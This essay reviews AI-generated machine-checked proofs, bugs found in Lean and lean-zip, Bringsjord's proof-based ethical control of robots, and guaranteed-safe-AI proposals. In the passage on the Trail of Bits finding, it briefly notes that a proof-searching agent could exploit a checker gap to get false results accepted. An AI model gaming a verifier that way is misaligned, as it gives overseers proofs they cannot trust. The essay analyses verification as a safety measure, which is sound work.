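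Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes a larger result, in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proved one stage of a compiler correct. The proof runs to about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours, while human experts had needed several months for a similar stage. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's ability, since it had the human proof as a template and people guided it. But the new stage differed in important ways, and one of the researchers had earlier tried to prove it by hand and set it aside. The agent also found that one part of the old method would not carry over, and proved this with a counterexample.

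*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) describes an agent called Aria that proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. It needed no human help with the proofs, but people had already decided what the lemmas should state.

Proofs that take little work to produce also weaken the old complaint of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that nobody will read the proofs verifiers produce. If the theorem states the right thing and the checker is sound, nobody needs to read the proof. Changing a program takes less work too, because an agent can repair the proof afterwards.

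A person still has to check the specification. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which is about a program that learns simple automata, an agent added the main correctness theorems and their proofs. The researchers reviewed every change, and say the reviewer's remaining task is to check that the theorems express the intended properties. Using an existing program as the standard avoids the need to write a new specification. The agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) do this when they speed up a program and prove that the new version matches the old. The new version will therefore repeat any wrong answers the old one gives.

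The file compressor lean-zip is a good test of the other conditions because ten AI agents built it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone is a weak specification, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, but the agents also proved theorems about the compression format.

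The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

The agent found a more serious error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside n + 24. When n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime sets aside 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. Better proofs about lean-zip would not have ruled out this error, because they all assume the runtime works correctly.

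Developers can choose which tools to trust, but they have to trust some. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a verified component in an Amazon privacy service. The component bypasses Lean's compiler, so its users have to trust the custom tool that extracts the running code instead.

Proof checkers matter more when no person reads the proofs. McCarthy expected that errors in a checker would rarely make it accept an invalid proof. IronFleet's tools had already had such an error, and in September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found another in Lean. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part was at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty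 one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, was not at fault. The false proof used an option that accepts the result of compiled code, and Lean lists this extra assumption if the user asks what a proof depends on. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days. But an agent that searches for anything the checker will accept might find such a gap without anyone intending it, so users should check the list of assumptions even if they never read the proof.

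AI does make it easier to find out whether the conditions hold. The Claude agent found the runtime error in a weekend, and Trail of Bits came across the Lean bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. But these discoveries came from running and inspecting software, which is the kind of evidence Fetzer wanted alongside proofs. AI-written proofs help least with the hardware, because someone still has to test the chip.

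## Formal proof as Bringsjord's route to ethically correct AI

Bringsjord has a practical interest in whether people can verify programs. Since the mid-2000s he has argued that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield should act only when there is a proof that the action is ethically permissible. A bug in the software that enforces this rule could let the robot do harm, so he wants that software verified too.

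The abstract of "A Vindication of Program Verification" mentions neither AI nor ethics. Bringsjord connects program verification to ethical AI elsewhere, most directly in a chapter from the same year. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) call for formal verification of the software layer that checks a robot's ethics. They complain that "exceedingly few individuals on Earth" are trained to do it. AI agents that write proofs have since eased this shortage, though *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still describes verification as rare in production systems.

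### From an ethical theory to a permitted action

The approach is a form of logicist AI, which means AI built from explicit statements in a formal logic and from machine reasoning over them. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set out the basic idea. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, divide it into four steps:

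1. People choose an ethical theory and write it as a code in a deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for obligation and permission.
2. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, works out from the code and from facts about the situation what the robot may do.
3. Engineers build this reasoning into the robot's operating system, below its other software, so that every plan has to pass through it.
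4. They install the system in a physical robot.

The 2006 paper adds that a robot must stop and consult people when the prover cannot reach a verdict. The third step guards against tampering and against modules added later. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and delete its ethical controls, which they can do because the controls sit on top of the operating system. They compare such controls to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can disable with instructions from the internet.

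### A robot that sells drugs

The chapter illustrates the method with a robot that looks after a poor patient. One module, GEN, gathers information. Another, COLT, which is supposed to give the robot empathy, makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs. The notation Ob(p) means that p is obligatory.

| Where the statement comes from | Statement |
|---|---|
| COLT | Ob(the robot takes care of the patient's needs) |
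| GEN | The patient needs money |
| GEN | The robot has no legal way to earn money |
| The robot's general knowledge | If it takes care of the needs of someone who needs money, it gives them money |
| The robot's general knowledge | If it gives money, it has money |
| The robot's general knowledge | If it has money, it sells drugs or earns money legally |
| The robot's general knowledge | If it sells drugs, it acts illegally |
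| The designers' ethical code | Ob(the robot does not act illegally) |

The contradiction takes a few steps to derive:

1. Suppose the robot takes care of the patient's needs. The patient needs money, so the robot gives the patient money.
2. It therefore has money, and so it either sells drugs or earns money legally.
3. It has no legal way to earn money, so it sells drugs, which is illegal.
4. Taking care of the patient therefore implies acting illegally. In standard deontic logic, if p implies q, then Ob(p) implies Ob(q). COLT makes taking care of the patient obligatory, so acting illegally is obligatory.
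5. The designers' code makes it obligatory *not* to act illegally. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so the statements are inconsistent.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that an ordinary theorem prover found the inconsistency. Checking the modules one at a time would have missed it, because neither COLT nor GEN contains anything forbidden. The ethical layer finds it by checking all the statements together, and can then block COLT's installation.

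They also suggest that the layer could repair the set of statements by making as few changes as possible. This is riskier, because deleting the ban on illegal acts removes the contradiction with one change, just as deleting the claim that the patient needs money does. Somebody has to specify which statements the layer may never delete.

Step 4 also applies the rule about obligations too loosely. The rule covers only implications that hold by logic alone, but the implication in step 4 depends on facts about one patient. If the robot's facts counted as theorems of logic, another rule of the same system would make it obligatory that the patient needs money. The chapter calls standard deontic logic "problematic" and uses it only as a first approximation.

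A note in the chapter suggests a way to reduce verification work. If programs have to supply a proof with each answer, a small proof checker can reject the bad answers, and only the checker needs verifying in the traditional way. This suits the rule that a robot may act only on a proof of permissibility. It suits the drug-selling check less well, because the layer approves a plan when the prover finds no contradiction. The checker can confirm a contradiction that the prover finds but not that none exists, so a prover that stops too early could let a harmful plan through. For the richer logics that Bringsjord prefers, no program can always determine whether a proof exists.

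### From "ought" to "will"

The 2006 paper gives an example of two hospital robots, one looking after a patient on life support and the other looking after a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. Bringsjord and his co-authors ask which of four ethical codes lets a prover derive the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug on time. Only a code that binds both robots succeeds. A code that merely forbids the second robot from delaying the drug fails because it implies nothing about life support.

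But even the successful code specifies only what the robots *ought* to do. The paper's conclusion about what they will do depends on the "natural and key assumption" that the robots meet all their stringent obligations. This is an empirical premise of the kind Fetzer had in mind. A robot with a stuck bit in its motor controller might switch off the life support even though the code forbids it and the proof contains no mistake.

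The assumption that a robot will do what it ought weakens one of the paper's main arguments for logic. Bringsjord and colleagues write that there seem to be only two ways to establish that software deserves trust, testing it or proving that it will behave as expected, and they object that testing relies on induction. But only observation can support the assumption, so a proof about the robot's behaviour also relies on induction.

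Fetzer could accept the aim stated elsewhere in the 2006 paper, to maximise the *probability* that the robot behaves in a certifiably ethical way. He would object to the 2021 description of the finished product as a machine that people can formally verify "to always act in accordance with an ethical theory". Bringsjord's concession about unreliable causation, in the abstract of his reply to Fetzer, also counts against "always".

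### Whose ethics?

A proof that an action is permissible is only as good as the code it starts from. One of the four hospital codes, a harsh utilitarian one, requires the robots to withhold the painkiller and to end life support so that the organs can go to five other patients. A prover would derive these duties as reliably as those of any other code. Bringsjord accepts this, and the 2006 paper leaves the choice of theory to human overseers. It also recommends against using robots in life-or-death situations if nobody can state the governing principles in plain language.

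The most detailed principle Bringsjord has helped to formalise is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) turn the doctrine into conditions that a prover can check. The action must not be forbidden, its net benefit must exceed a threshold, the agent must intend a good effect and no bad one, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. They found a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, too hard to formalise and left it out.

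They tried the conditions on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing a person in front of it. Switching met the conditions, but pushing did not. To decide whether the one person's death is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions that person and checks whether the two still survive. They survive in the switch case, but in the push case the trolley hits them, so that person's death counts as a means.

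This test gives the usual verdicts but is cruder than the doctrine because it removes the whole person, not just the death. If the fall also broke the person's watch, the test would count the broken watch as a means of saving the two. The encyclopedia lists a related difficulty, the problem of closeness, among the standard criticisms of double effect. Someone who pushes a person in front of a trolley might deny intending the death, since it is the body that stops the trolley. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect".

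They defend the choice of doctrine partly by citing experiments in which people's judgements followed it regardless of their background. These experiments are good evidence that a robot built this way would behave as people expect, but weaker evidence that it would behave rightly.

### From English to logic

Even when everyone agrees on a principle, someone has to translate it into formulas, and the 2017 paper shows how easily this goes wrong. Its first condition, stated in English, is that the action is not forbidden, but the formula printed below it requires that the robot's axioms do *not* prove that the action is not forbidden. As printed, the formula would fail a clearly permitted action and pass a clearly forbidden one. The extra negation is probably a misprint, and the simulations gave sensible results. But a proof checker would have accepted correct proofs from either version.

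The logic itself can also cause trouble. The 2006 paper discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a surgeon, Jones. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact he doesn't perform it. The situation is ordinary, but standard deontic logic implies both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to.

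Such a contradiction is dangerous in a robot, because a prover can use it to derive that any action is permissible. People often fail in their duties, so a hospital robot would meet these cases regularly. The 2017 paper reports that its obligation operator, which depends on the situation, blocks the standard contradictions.

Examples can help to catch bad translations. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) describes a method in which a language model and a logical solver check a formalisation against concrete instances of the problem. In tests, these checks had "near-perfect empirical precision". For an ethical code, people would also have to agree on the right verdict in each instance.

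### What the robot perceives

A robot also needs accurate information about its surroundings. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. In the paper's simulations, the prover took less than a second to show that an attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to show that a police officer's must not. But the programmers had given it the facts. In a real shooting, the AI would have to work out from cameras and other sensors who intends what and who is acting in self-defence. If it mistook a victim who had grabbed a gun for the attacker, it could give a valid proof that the victim's gun must lock.

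Bringsjord knows that sensors are unreliable. His other 2021 paper with Govindarajulu and Giancola, on adjudication, calls inconsistency "a virtual guarantee" when several artificial agents report what they sense. It proposes an adjudicating agent that compares the arguments for conflicting reports and recommends an action with a justification. Such an agent is useful when the reports disagree, but it can't help much when every camera makes the same mistake.

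*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds a similar gap. It accepts that logics of belief, desire and intention give a useful account of agents in relatively well-structured settings, but warns that they don't always capture agents in complex physical and social environments, where an agent's beliefs about the world may be wrong.

### Trained networks

Bringsjord's method fits an AI whose goals and rules are written as formulas. Today's leading models are instead neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a formal specification of good conduct to verify them against.

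Govindarajulu and Bringsjord foresaw part of this problem in 2017. They designed their double-effect check so that it could also be added to a neural network, provided that people can find out what the system intends and what it takes to be prohibited. Behaviour alone can't settle the result. If two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs, that car fails the test and the other passes. Complete black boxes are therefore "impossible to verify", and asking such a system to state its intentions means relying on its honesty.

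In an undated webinar, *On the Dark (Lingustic) Arts Practiced by Today's Large Language Models*, Bringsjord argues more broadly that "foundation models" should not be foundations for AI. He accuses large language models of mendacity, sophistry and other "dark arts", and thinks science and engineering can protect people only by abandoning or moving beyond them. In a 2018 chapter, he and his colleagues argue that machine-learning machines do not really learn. Searches turned up no statement by him on ethical machines from 2025 or 2026, but he taught a course on logic-based AI in the autumn of 2025.

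Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) share this criticism. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, they write that the decisions of language models "cannot be explained or audited", and propose a logic-based reasoner instead. The criticism is a good reason not to trust a language model's statements about its own intentions. But it doesn't show that a logic-based system could do the work people now use these models for, and few developers will switch without evidence that it can.

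Bringsjord has also been more accommodating. In the paper on mass shootings, he and his coauthors say they "would be thrilled" if someone combined statistical learning with transparent ethical principles that people can verify. *Springdrift* (2026) describes something close to this, a system for running language-model agents that includes a fixed calculus for resolving conflicts between norms. Each norm has a strength (required, ought or indifferent) and a priority level. The levels run from 6000 for ethical norms through 5000 for legal, 4500 for prudential and 3500 for physical safety, down to 1000 for etiquette. The same inputs always give the same verdict, so people can inspect how the calculus reached it. They may still wonder why physical safety should rank below prudence. The calculus also depends on an accurate description of what the agent is about to do.

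### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known recent proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

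These parts correspond closely to Bringsjord's facts about the situation, his ethical code and his theorem prover. The newer proposal differs mainly in addressing the safety of effects instead of the full range of moral duties, and in allowing probabilistic guarantees. It can therefore handle uncertainty, which the 2017 version of double effect could not, but a bound on probability is only as trustworthy as the world model behind it.

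Critics of the proposal partly repeat Fetzer's argument. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the world. Fetzer said this about programs in 1988, and Barwise said it about mathematical models in general. The proposal already accepts this limit, since its guarantees hold only "relative to the world model".

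Dickson's other main objection, that the world is too complex to model well enough, goes further than Fetzer's. A chip is fairly easy to model because its makers design it to fit a description and can throw away any chips that don't. Patients, crowds and economies are harder to model because nobody designs them that way. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a dangerous virus, for instance, someone would need a model of how every possible sequence could affect the human body.

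Fetzer's remedy, testing, is also harder to apply here. Engineers can test a chip billions of times, but they can't release viruses to find out whether a world model correctly predicts the resulting deaths. AI-written proofs don't remove this difficulty, because making proofs easier to produce provides no new evidence about the human body.

The objection has less force against narrower guarantees. It is much easier to prove that a drug pump's software will never order more than a fixed dose than to prove that a hospital robot will never harm a patient. The proof about the pump needs a model of the software and the motor, and doctors decide what dose is safe.
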